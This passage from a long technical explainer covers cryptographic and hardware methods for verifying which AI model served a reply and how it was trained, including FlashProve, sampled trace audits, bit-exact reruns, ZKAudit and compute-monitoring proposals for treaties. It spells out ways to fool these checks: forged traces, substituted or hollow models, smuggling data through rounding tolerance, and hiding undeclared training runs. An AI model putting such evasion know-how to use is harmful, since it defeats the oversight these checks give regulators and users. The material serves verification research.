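Even a proof that covers the whole reply only links the reply to a commitment. A dishonest service could commit to a cheaper model, label the commitment "Maverick" and still produce valid proofs. Ticong explains that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party who can vouch for its contents. In a system like Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public. For a secret model, an independent party would have to examine the weights or test the model behind the commitment.

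A model's size is no guarantee either. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, which Gong, Liu and Li presented in 2026. The prover commits to a model with the advertised number of layers and weights, but sets many of the weights to zero or to simple patterns that need hardly any computation. The proofs are valid even though the model needs less computation than its size suggests.

Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that the verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. But the Lean verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one in C++ that has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test. Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code might not match, and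 encourages others to compare them.

Google's quantum proof failed in the program around the cryptography. Similarly, a bug in FlashProve's C++ verifier could let a forged proof through. A bug in the prover could leak the weights, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. According to Song, the Lean proofs of secrecy cover only single requests, although FlashProve gets its speed from batches.

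ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's statement that its own model, Claude, devised the system's improvements by finding new ways to apply published cryptographic tools. Claude's role makes independent review especially useful here.

### Leaks outside the proof

A zero-knowledge proof protects the weights only from someone who studies the proof itself. Infobae reports that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and that Anthropic warns that differences in how long requests take to prove might reveal something about the weights. The current version doesn't protect against this.

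Song argues that failed proofs leak information too. Suppose a provider serves the floating-point model and tries to prove each reply with the integer model. When the two models disagree too much, the provider has to refuse the proof. Whether this happens depends partly on the secret weights, so each refusal or success gives the customer a little information about the weights.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a competitor has two guesses about the weights and knows that a certain kind of prompt would lead to refusals 1% of the time under one guess and 3% under the other. After 1,000 such prompts, it would expect about 10 refusals under the first guess and 30 under the second, which is enough to tell them apart. This is much easier than recovering billions of weights, but it would violate the strict definition of zero knowledge. The argument comes from Song's preprint, and Anthropic's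 published list of limitations, as the press describes it, doesn't include this leak. A provider could avoid the leak by serving the integer model, because it could then prove every reply.

### An unreviewed proposal to remove the mismatch

Song is an independent researcher, and his system, FlashProve-Next, isn't an Anthropic project. In a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, he claims it can prove which ordinary floating-point model produced a reply, even when the reply involves random choices, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning. He also claims that its commitment can be reused indefinitely.

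In this design, the server runs the model normally and records intermediate values. The provider then commits to the record and proves only a random sample of the steps. Each sampled step starts from the values the server recorded, and the proof shows that the result is within the rounding error the hardware could cause. Small differences therefore can't build up over a whole reply as they do between a floating-point model and an integer one.

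In Song's tests on five models, the checks on individual steps rejected none of more than 1.8 million honest blocks of matrix calculations. But his fullest proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. The proof also worked on a four-billion-weight model, but with a much smaller sample of steps, which gives a weaker guarantee. On a 30-billion-weight model, he tested only a component, which used public weights and wasn't tied to the reply the server sent.

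Song acknowledges that under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in some categories, or replace almost half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. He chose these settings to catch a provider that swaps the entire model, which would make every step wrong. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work. His mathematical proof that the newest version hides everything it should is also incomplete.

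### Connecting a safety test to the model in use

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for dangerous behaviour in March. The developer attaches a FlashProve proof to each test reply. The evaluator checks that all the proofs refer to the same commitment and publishes that commitment with its results. In June, a hospital that uses the model receives a reply with a proof and checks the proof against the published commitment. If the proof covers the whole reply and passes under the strict rule, the weights that the evaluator tested give exactly this reply to the hospital's prompt.

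The hospital doesn't have to trust the developer's label or the company that runs the server. The evaluator is the trusted source that the commitment needs, but it has to test the integer model used for the proofs, because the floating-point original can behave differently. Testing only the original would leave the same doubt as Schnabl and colleagues' audit of a compressed model. Any later training would change the weights, so the new model would need a new commitment and test.

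The proof doesn't improve the earlier test. If the evaluator missed a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, every proof in June will still be valid. The same weights can also behave differently with another system prompt, with access to tools, or without the filters that blocked harmful requests during the test. For the test results to carry over, the evaluator has to record these conditions, and somebody has to check that they still apply.

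Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to require companies to serve only approved models. A proof for one reply doesn't show which model produced the others, so a company could provide proofs to the regulator and serve an unapproved model to customers who never ask for them. If the law required a proof with every reply, customers could notice when one was missing. But a proof takes roughly 70 times as much computation as processing the prompt, so few companies could comply. Companies could instead prove a random sample of replies, as long as they couldn't predict which replies would be chosen. None of these measures would reveal a model that a company uses only internally.

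For now FlashProve is a research tool. Anthropic describes it as intermediate progress, doesn't maintain the code, and hasn't announced plans to use it for Claude. Its most practical use may be investigating failures, because a valid proof that the model produced a dangerous answer would rule out a substituted model or a tampered reply.

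## Checking a random sample of a committed execution record

FlashProve checks every step between a prompt and a reply, so its proofs take a lot of computation. A method that needs less computation treats the model's run like the log of eight entries. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree, and the auditor chooses a few at random for the provider to reveal. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of this kind that takes milliseconds. However, the auditor may miss cheating, and each audit reveals actual values from inside the model.

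### Following a path back to the prompt

A neural network computes in layers. Each node multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function φ to the sum:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i).

The result a_j is the node's activation, and the list of all activations is the execution trace. The provider commits to the weights once, after training. Each audit then has four steps:

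1. The provider runs the model and sends the reply, together with the root of a Merkle tree built over the trace.
2. The auditor sends a random number. It selects a path that starts at one node in the output layer, continues to one of the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. For each node on the path, the provider reveals the activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights it applies to them, with the sibling hashes for each.
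4. The auditor checks the hashes, recomputes each node on the path and accepts if all the results match.

Take a toy network with two inputs, two middle nodes and one output, where φ leaves positive numbers unchanged:

```
inputs:   x1 = 1,  x2 = 2
middle:   h1 = 2·x1 + 1·x2 = 4
          h2 = 1·x1 + 2·x2 = 5
output:   y  = 1·h1 + 2·h2 = 14
```

Suppose the provider wants to report 20 instead of 14. If it changes only the output, the auditor always catches it, because every path starts at the output. So the provider also changes h2 to 8. The output now passes its check, since 4 + 2×8 = 20, but h2 fails, since the inputs give 5. The auditor catches the forgery only if the sampled path goes through h2 rather than h1, which happens half the time.

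Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single nodes anywhere in the trace. But in their experiments, the traces of different models differed mainly in the later layers, so a check on an early node would usually pass. A path has to connect the reply to the prompt, which the provider can't change.

### Different models leave different traces

The protocol's security depends on trace separation, which requires that if two models give clearly different outputs for the same prompt, their activations also differ by at least a set amount, except with a small probability ε_sep. Anchuri and colleagues show that if the path check misses a trace this far from the correct one with probability at most ε_test, a provider that runs the wrong model and commits to that model's real trace escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_test. If these were 1% and 4%, for example, the auditor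 would miss at most 5% of substitutions.

No theorem guarantees that neural networks have this property, so Anchuri and colleagues measured it. They trained one copy of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to distinguish dogs from cats, and another to distinguish dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 photos of dogs and compared activations along 50 random paths per photo. Activations in the earliest layers were almost identical, but the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. Two copies trained for the same task on different photos of dogs also differed, by at least 0.081.

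One test on language models compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Over 25 short texts, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first of the models' 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

This is good evidence for these pairs of models. But a dishonest service might be more likely to substitute a compressed copy of the right model, and the experiments didn't include one. Anchuri and colleagues expect the protocol to catch such a copy if its outputs differ enough, but they warn that a dishonest service could exploit the coarser rounding in compressed models.

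### Forged traces

A dishonest provider can take the output of the model it ran and invent a trace that seems to produce it, instead of submitting the real trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The first works backward from the desired output by inverting the weight matrices, and they tested it on a three-layer network. The second adjusts the values in thousands of small steps until the output fits, and they tested it on the same network and on Llama-2-7B. The last swaps the most and least likely next tokens in Llama's real output, then adjusts the activations near the input to match.

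None of the forged traces closely matched the honest one. On Llama, the average difference along a path was at least 0.373 for the gradual adjustment and 0.031 for the swap.

These figures measure the distance between a forged trace and the honest one, which the auditor doesn't have, so they don't directly show how often an auditor would catch the forgeries. The auditor can only check whether each node follows from the nodes that feed into it. In the toy network, the forged output is 6 away from the honest one and still passes its own check. In the swap attack, the forger changes values near the input and computes the rest with the real model, so presumably only the checks near the input would fail.

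A forger who can get the desired output by changing a single node is hard to catch. If the layer has N nodes, a random path exposes the change with probability 1/N. This probability was one half in the toy network, but it is about 0.024% in a layer with 4,096 nodes, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave protection against arbitrary forgeries by language model providers as an open problem. They didn't test how much a forger could gain from changing one node.

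They suggest checking several paths, or concentrating on the layers where tampering matters most. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that selects layers by their importance to the output. The paper reports that this system resists targeted attacks up to 48% better than the best earlier method, but it assumes that the model is public.

### Milliseconds instead of minutes

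Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM, the full proof system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B and the same consumer graphics card:

| | zkLLM | Sampled path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 0.007 per opening |
| Proof size | 183 KB | about 3.4 MB |
| Time to verify | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Catches a false reply | Almost certainly | With a probability that depends on the cheat |

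Committing to the trace is about 67,000 times faster than making the full proof, but the sampled proof is about 19 times larger. The speed advantage over newer systems such as FlashProve is smaller.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose that auditing one reply exposes a cheat with probability 1%. The probability that n independent audits expose it at least once is 1 − 0.99^n:

| Audits | Chance of exposing the cheat |
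|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

In practice, more fabricated runs can pass random checks than such formulas allow. *SciCheck* (2026), which applies random checks to training, reports pass rates between 31% and 49% for fabricated runs where the formula allowed at most 35%.

The calculation also assumes that the provider cheats in every reply the auditor checks. If it cheats in only one reply out of 100, a random audit has a 0.01% chance of exposing it, and the auditor needs about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider instead cheats in every reply by changing one node out of 4,096, the auditor needs about 12,300 audits for the same chance.

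Even if each check is unlikely to detect cheating, checks can deter a company that serves millions of replies and faces a penalty if caught. Suppose substituting a cheaper model saves the company one cent per reply, the auditor checks one reply in 1,000, and each check has a 1% chance of exposing the substitution. Each dishonest reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a penalty, so cheating loses money on average if the penalty is above $1,000. Anchuri and colleagues also suggest that customers could pay only for replies that pass.

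This reasoning fails when a lot depends on one run, such as a final safety test before a model's release, because a 1% chance of exposure is then little protection. If each path has a 1% chance of exposure, the auditor could raise the overall chance to 95% by checking 300 random paths through the same trace, but the proof would grow to about a gigabyte. Catching a single altered node with the same confidence would take a proof of about 42 gigabytes.

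Anchuri and colleagues offer a stronger check for cases where two servers hold the model and disagree about its output. The servers commit to their traces, and a referee repeatedly halves the disputed section until it finds the first value on which they differ. For a trace of 50 million values, this takes 26 rounds, and the referee has to recompute only one node. The referee always identifies the correct claim if at least one server is honest. But the provider has to share its weights with the second server, and both servers have to round numbers exactly the same way.

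The auditor must also choose the path after the provider has committed to the trace. If a hash determined the path instead, as in FlashProve, a provider could keep altering a forged trace until it passed. Even if each attempt had a 95% chance of being caught, the provider would need only about 20 attempts on average. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without this exchange between auditor and provider for future work. For now, the result convinces only the auditor and people who trust that the auditor chose the path at random.

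### What the openings reveal

The provider withholds most of the trace but reveals the actual values of any entries it opens. Anchuri and colleagues state that their protocol isn't zero-knowledge. One audit of Llama-2-7B reveals about 786,000 activations and, by their estimate, a similar amount of data about the weights.

They don't estimate how much leaks over many audits, but the sampling rule gives a rough answer. Each path visits one random node per layer and reveals all the weights that node applies to its inputs. In a layer with 4,096 nodes, the expected share of weights that the auditor has seen after n paths is

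1 − (1 − 1/4096)^n.

After 300 paths, the auditor has seen about 7% of the layer's weights, and after 12,300 paths about 95%. The same formula gives the chance of catching a provider that alters one node in that layer each time. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure of catching such a provider will therefore see about 95% of the layer's weights. The provider would have to trust the auditor almost as much as it would trust a human reviewer who sees everything.

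Activations also depend on the user's prompt, so an auditor might learn something about a private conversation. Baser and colleagues make this objection to TOPLOC, another verification method that exposes a model's internal values.

### Hiding the opened values

Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep the opened values secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that those values pass the auditor's checks. They expect this to be much faster than a proof about the whole run, because the proof would cover only the path, but they haven't built it.

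Song uses a similar idea in FlashProve-Next. The sampled values and their Merkle paths stay inside a second proof, which masks them with new random numbers each time. If his unfinished proof of secrecy holds, the limit on what an observer can learn from each proof doesn't depend on how many openings came before.

Trusted hardware can also hide the openings. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider divides the model into blocks of layers and sends the customer hashes of the values passed between them. The customer later picks a block at random. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side checks the stored values against the hashes, recomputes the block and reports to the customer only whether the result matches. The environment never has to hold the whole model, so the method can work for models too large to fit in it. But the customer has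 to trust the chip, and Jin and colleagues don't try to address attacks on trusted hardware.

The system also accepts small differences between the recorded and recomputed values, because the provider normally runs the model on GPUs, while the check runs on an ordinary processor, which rounds differently.

### Why honest machines disagree

The order of additions can change a rounded sum, as the FlashProve example with 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 showed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the differences between machines to several causes. GPUs add products in small groups, and the chip's design determines how. An A100, for instance, adds eight products at a time in a common number format. The software then combines the groups in a way that can depend on the length of the text and the number of requests in the batch. GPUs also use built-in approximations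 for functions such as exponentials.

Cankaya found that an H100 and an H200 gave identical results for the same prompt, while an A100 gave slightly different ones. An auditor who reruns a request on a different type of chip can therefore get numbers that don't match an honest provider's. Comparing hashes of the results doesn't help, because even the smallest difference changes the whole hash. The usual solution is to accept any result within a set tolerance.

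A wider tolerance also lets more forgeries pass. When Anchuri and colleagues forged traces for the small network by inverting its weight matrices, none matched the honest trace at every layer to within 0.0001, but about 12% matched to within 0.01 and 73% to within 0.1.

Cankaya also worries that providers could use the tolerance to hide messages or extra work. Suppose the tolerance lets a provider choose between two almost equally likely words once in every 100 words. Each choice can carry one bit of a secret message, so a service that writes ten million words a day could smuggle about 12 kilobytes a day out of a monitored data centre.

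A provider could also process extra, unreported requests in the same batch. When Cankaya ran a model on an A100 and replayed the run on an H100, a wrong batch size changed the results no more than the change of chip did. With a tolerance wide enough to allow for an honest provider's change of chip, the check would have missed the extra requests. Changing how the model's weights were compressed made a difference more than 20 times as large, so it was much easier to detect.

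### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya argues that most of these differences aren't random and that an auditor can reproduce them exactly. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results for nearly all the models he tested. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finished. For other models, the provider has to record five things:

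- the type of chip
- the exact weights in the format it used
- how it divided the model among several chips
- the software versions and any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

The auditor doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four Nvidia GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100) round their results. He tested it on parts of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. When the GPUs used one of Nvidia's software libraries, the program reproduced every value, including 71 million from one attention block. With the library that models normally use, the one remaining mismatch was for a 100-token text on the H100, where the program got 38% of the values in one step wrong because the library used a proprietary method that it couldn't imitate.

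When a rerun reproduces the original results exactly, the auditor doesn't need a tolerance. The provider can store a single hash for each reply, taken from a value near the end of the calculation that depends on almost everything before it. If the auditor's rerun gives a different hash, something in the provider's record is wrong. The auditor still has to sample replies, but a false record is unlikely to pass if it is sampled. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

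Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of typical length to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors a day, or at least 30 with the extra computation needed to imitate the rounding. His program doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips, training, or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest language models.

The auditor also needs the exact weights for such a rerun, so the method alone does not preserve the secrecy that a redacted trail should. Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors, so it could in principle run inside the trusted environment that Jin and colleagues use and replace their tolerance with an exact comparison. Neither work tests this combination. Exact rounding could also remove the tolerance from the path protocol, but a forged change to one node out of 4,096 would still show up on only one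 path in 4,096.

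## Proofs about how a model was trained

The audits described so far start from a finished model. A developer might also make claims about how the model was trained, such as that the training data contained no stolen photographs or that training used less computation than a legal limit. An auditor can't verify these claims from the final weights alone, so the certificate has to cover the training itself.

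Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors (backpropagation), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A proof of training has to show that the developer carried out these steps correctly, from the initial weights to the final ones.

### ZKAudit

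In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZKAudit, by their account the first system to do this privately for neural networks on realistic datasets. It has a training phase and an audit phase. The training phase works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples, so that the developer can't pick an order that manipulates the result.
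3. The developer trains the model and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each batch, showing that the committed examples and the old weights give the new weights.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the audit phase, an outsider sends the developer a question in the form of a program that takes the training data and the weights as input. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with another zero-knowledge proof. This proof also hashes the weights, so the developer can't answer using a different model.

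A training step often changes a weight by a tiny amount, and a proof system that works with whole numbers can lose that change when it rounds. Earlier systems always rounded down, so that 7 ÷ 4 gave 1. Rounding down reduced accuracy on a standard image test by up to 11 percentage points. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. To divide a by c, the prover supplies the answer b and a remainder r that satisfy 2a + c = 2c·b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c. For 7 ÷ 4 this is 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, so b is 2.

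Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small recommender system trained on film ratings. The classifiers, trained to recognise skin diseases, flowers or cars, were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary training. The recommender system was as accurate as usual. The researchers carried out the training but only estimated the cost of proving every step. For a classifier, this could be as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of accuracy of up to 1%.

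They also priced three kinds of audit:

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where a film ranks among others for a user, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | None of about 1,000 training images resembles a given image | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the inputs to training change | $8,456 |

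The censorship audit is for users who suspect that a platform ranks an item lower than its own model would. The developer proves the item's rank among a random sample of others. Estimating the rank to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, requires a sample of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) items. The audits used samples of 600 and 14,979 items, which correspond to a 10% chance of error. The counterfactual audit takes the most computation because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs.

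In the copyright audit, the developer proves that certain features of every training image differ from those of the rightsholder's image. Because the training phase ties the weights to the committed images, the developer can't leave a copied image out of the audit. But ZKAudit can start from a public model that someone else trained, and the proof doesn't cover that model's training data.

### Where the data came from

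A proof of training shows that the developer used the committed data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the examples to plant a flaw in the model. The proof would also be valid for a poisoned dataset. Fairness certificates that rely on a provider's own training records have the same gap.

One partial solution is to put rules about the data into the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model. The developer commits to a set of allowed examples and a policy with quotas. The proof fails if the developer uses an example outside the set, exceeds a quota, or skips or reorders a training update. The public learns whether the developer followed the policy but doesn't see the examples.

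Suppose the policy allows at most 5% of the examples to come from medical records. The proof can show that no more than 5% are labeled "medical", but somebody has to vouch for the labels. A hospital could sign each record before supplying it, and the proof could then include a check of the signatures. Data that a developer collects from the open web are usually unsigned.

### A design for the largest models

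Proofs of every training step remain too slow for the largest models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) judged that zero-knowledge proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. He suggested instead that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster to check a transcript of the training. The transcript would include the code, the order of the data and periodic copies of the weights.

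Newer systems are faster but still cover only small changes to a model. VeriLoRA (2026) proves updates to a small set of extra weights attached to a language model with 13 billion weights. Each update takes about 250 seconds to prove on one A100 GPU, so 10,000 updates would take 29 days. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can fold the proofs of single steps into one certificate for the whole run, but each of those proofs must still be computed first.

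In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed to avoid most of this work by proving only random samples of the run. Their design is for pre-training, the long initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. It relies on three records:

- **A specification committed in advance.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a description of one complete training step. The description includes the model's layers, the order of additions and the seeds for all random choices, and it stays secret.
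- **Network observations.** The largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many connected machines. A device called a network tap copies the traffic between the machines and publishes hashes of it.
- **Commitments during the run.** At every step, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values from each layer. A hash chain links the steps.

The network tap is the only one of these that the developer doesn't produce. Without it, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the tap. A weaker version uses the developer's network cards, running software that the hardware attests to.

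The auditor also commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the developer's record is fixed. The seed determines which steps and values to check, so the developer can't know in advance where it could cheat without being caught.

### Checking one value

Take a toy network that runs on two machines. In some training step, the first machine multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4), gets 11 and sends it to the second machine. The auditor's seed selects this value. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs and gives the numbers to a zkVM as secret input. The zkVM then checks that:

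1. the training specification has the hash that the developer published in advance
2. the inputs 1 and 2 belong to the Merkle tree of inputs for this step
3. the weights 3 and 4 belong to the tree of weights for this step
4. 1×3 + 2×4 gives 11, with the rounding that the GPU would apply
5. the 11 belongs to the tree of outputs
6. the same 11 appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

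The auditor receives a proof that all six checks succeeded, without seeing any of the numbers. Anchuri and colleagues suggested hiding sampled values in the same way for single replies.

The fourth check is unusual because it covers the floating-point calculation that the GPU performed, whereas FlashProve covers a whole-number version of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add special circuits to the zkVM that split a floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and test whether the GPU rounded it correctly. Checking one multiplication and addition would take about 90 equations, compared with about 1,000 processor instructions if the zkVM emulated the operation in software.

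Freivalds' check, which tests a whole matrix product at once, doesn't work here because it adds the numbers in a different order and would reject correctly computed results. The zkVM therefore recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10^20, but the check will probably miss a single wrong entry. A typical product in a model with 405 billion weights has about 34 million entries, so the chance of recomputing the incorrect entry is about 0.014%.

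### What it would cost

Sceptics have relied on cost as their main argument. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They reply that this applies to proving everything, and estimate a far smaller cost for their own design. The example is a training run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a budget of $100 million:

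| Item | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing the intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs for a mixture of small and large checks | 0.33% | Estimate |

The total is roughly 2–10% of the budget. However, the low figure for proofs assumes only ten checks of a complete training step and thousands of checks of single operations. Each complete check would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. If the developer had cheated in 1% of the steps, ten complete checks would have less than a 10% chance of including one of those steps. The security analysis in the same paper assumes 1,000 sampled steps, which reduces the chance of missing every dishonest step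 to about 1 in 23,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 complete checks would cost $7–14 million, which would bring the total to 9–24% of the budget.

If a run of 100,000 steps has one bad step, 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of including it. The paper calls this level of assurance "detection-grade", meaning that it can expose widespread cheating but doesn't certify every step.

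Storage limits the audit too. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer would have to keep everything, recreate old steps exactly from occasional copies, or finish auditing each stretch of training before deleting its data.

### What has to work first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't run their proposed protocol from start to finish, but they have measured how much exact repeatability slows training. They list thirteen open problems and think three of them matter most.

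The proof of backpropagation is the riskiest. Nobody has yet produced one for a complete language model with the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The first goal is to do so for a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a redesign.

A second problem is that forcing GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order slows the backward pass of the attention calculation by 23% to 82%. The target is less than 5%. The remaining problem is that the network tap captures a stream of unlabelled bytes. The software that sends data between GPUs can arrange the same values in different ways, so the auditor needs a fixed rule for finding the 11 from the toy example in the stream.

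The design also doesn't yet cover much of how companies now train their best models, including mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. It can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a usable prototype is about 36 months away and that custom chips would take six to ten years. Their estimate seems optimistic because it depends on many groups making progress at once.

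### Limits on computation and filters on data

If the design works, a developer could make promises before training and prove afterwards that it kept them. The most useful promise for regulators may be a limit on total computation. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 floating-point operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and it relies on developers to report the figure.

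The training specification determines how many operations each step takes, so the total follows from the number of steps. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If that had been spread over 100,000 steps, each step would have taken 3.8 × 10^20 operations, and a developer who had promised to stay below 10^25 could have run only about 26,300 steps. The proof for each step includes a running total and fails if the total exceeds the promised limit.

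A developer could try to understate the total in three ways:

- It could train a larger model than it declared. The weights would then fill a Merkle tree of a different shape, and the first check of a weight would fail.
- It could train for more steps. The network tap would count more exchanges between machines than the published record contains.
- It could use more data. If it used twice as much as it declared, half of the batches would contain examples from outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks would discover this with a probability of 1 − 2^−7, or about 99%. If it used only 10% more, the auditor would need 49 checks.

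Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only this promise would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in proofs, because large violations leave such obvious traces.

Promises about the content of the data are harder to verify. A developer might promise that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would flag almost none of the training documents as instructions for making weapons. The zkVM could run the classifier on a secret random sample. If it flagged none of 15,000 documents, we could be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.02% of the whole collection, but in a collection of a billion documents that could still be almost 200,000. The classifier may also miss instructions that someone has disguised. ZKAudit's copyright audit checks every item instead of a sample, but at about 10 cents per image, checking a billion images would cost $100 million.

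Proving that a trained model meets its objective takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed training objective on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation these proofs require doesn't depend on the number of training steps. They can show that the training succeeded, but not how much computation or which data the developer used.

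### The run that nobody declared

The hardest promise to verify is that a developer trained no other models. Suppose a company trains a declared model in one data centre and produces a perfect set of proofs for it, while secretly training a much more powerful model in a second data centre. The proofs would be the same if the second data centre were unused, so an inspector can't use them to detect the secret run.

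The inspector needs a second record that the audited party doesn't write, as with the agent that left an email out of its log. For AI training, this means knowing where the advanced chips are and what they are running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists these as separate goals in its *Summary* (2026) of its research on international agreements.

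Also in June 2026, MIRI published a proposal for observing known data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers an agreement between rival states such as the US and China. He expects that checking only totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, won't be enough to stop secret development. His system instead records all the work that the monitored computers do:

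1. Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The hashes go to the verifier, and the data stay with the owner.
2. The owner keeps the data and a list of what each computation was for.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed evaluation facility inside its own data centre.
4. At least three independent computer systems, trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party, repeat the computation and check that it was allowed.
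5. If all the systems agree, the facility releases a short verdict.

The main requirement is that all outgoing traffic must come from declared work. If a company used the servers for an undeclared training run, the results would have to leave through a tap, where a random check could find traffic that didn't match any declared computation. A government that wants to cheat undetected has to get past every check, so even sparse checks may deter it.

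The owner could also try to keep the results inside the servers or smuggle them out by another route. The verifier could clear hidden data by having the servers fill their memory with random numbers and then testing whether the numbers are all there. It could block other routes by filtering the power lines and jamming radio signals. Cankaya would aim to keep leaks below a few thousand bits per second and doesn't think it necessary to stop them all. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take about 200 years, although a short, valuable answer would take seconds.

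Cankaya also gives examples of rules that states might agree on. One would require developers to report AI systems during and after training and to commit to every checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and the data used along the way. An independent body would receive the commitments but not the weights or the data. The same would apply to the software that surrounds a model when people use it. If investigators later found an unfamiliar model in use, the developer would have to match it to an earlier commitment or explain why it couldn't.

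Zero-knowledge proofs are only a "tentative plan B" in the system, and could replace the evaluation facility if they come to require little enough computation. Cankaya doesn't want to rely on trusted execution environments either, because he doubts that commercial chip makers could convince rival states that their products were secure against every government, including the makers' own.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (ICML 2026) proposes verifying only that a data centre is not training a frontier model. Such training requires GPUs to work together on a much larger scale than answering users' questions, which can be divided into separate compartments. The paper presents tests of whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized, and argues that no data centre could pass them while training a frontier model. An inspector wouldn't have to learn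 what the computers were working on. But the tests would also rule out legitimate training, so they suit data centres that have promised not to train models at all.

### Secret methods and secret hardware

Companies may refuse such inspections because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually hide the data and the weights but not the procedure, because the verifier has to know what is being proved. ZKAudit, for example, reveals the model's architecture.

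Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the specification part of the secret input. The program that checks the proofs is public, but it works for any model, so it reveals nothing about a particular one. They say an auditor could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size, which regulators would probably know already.
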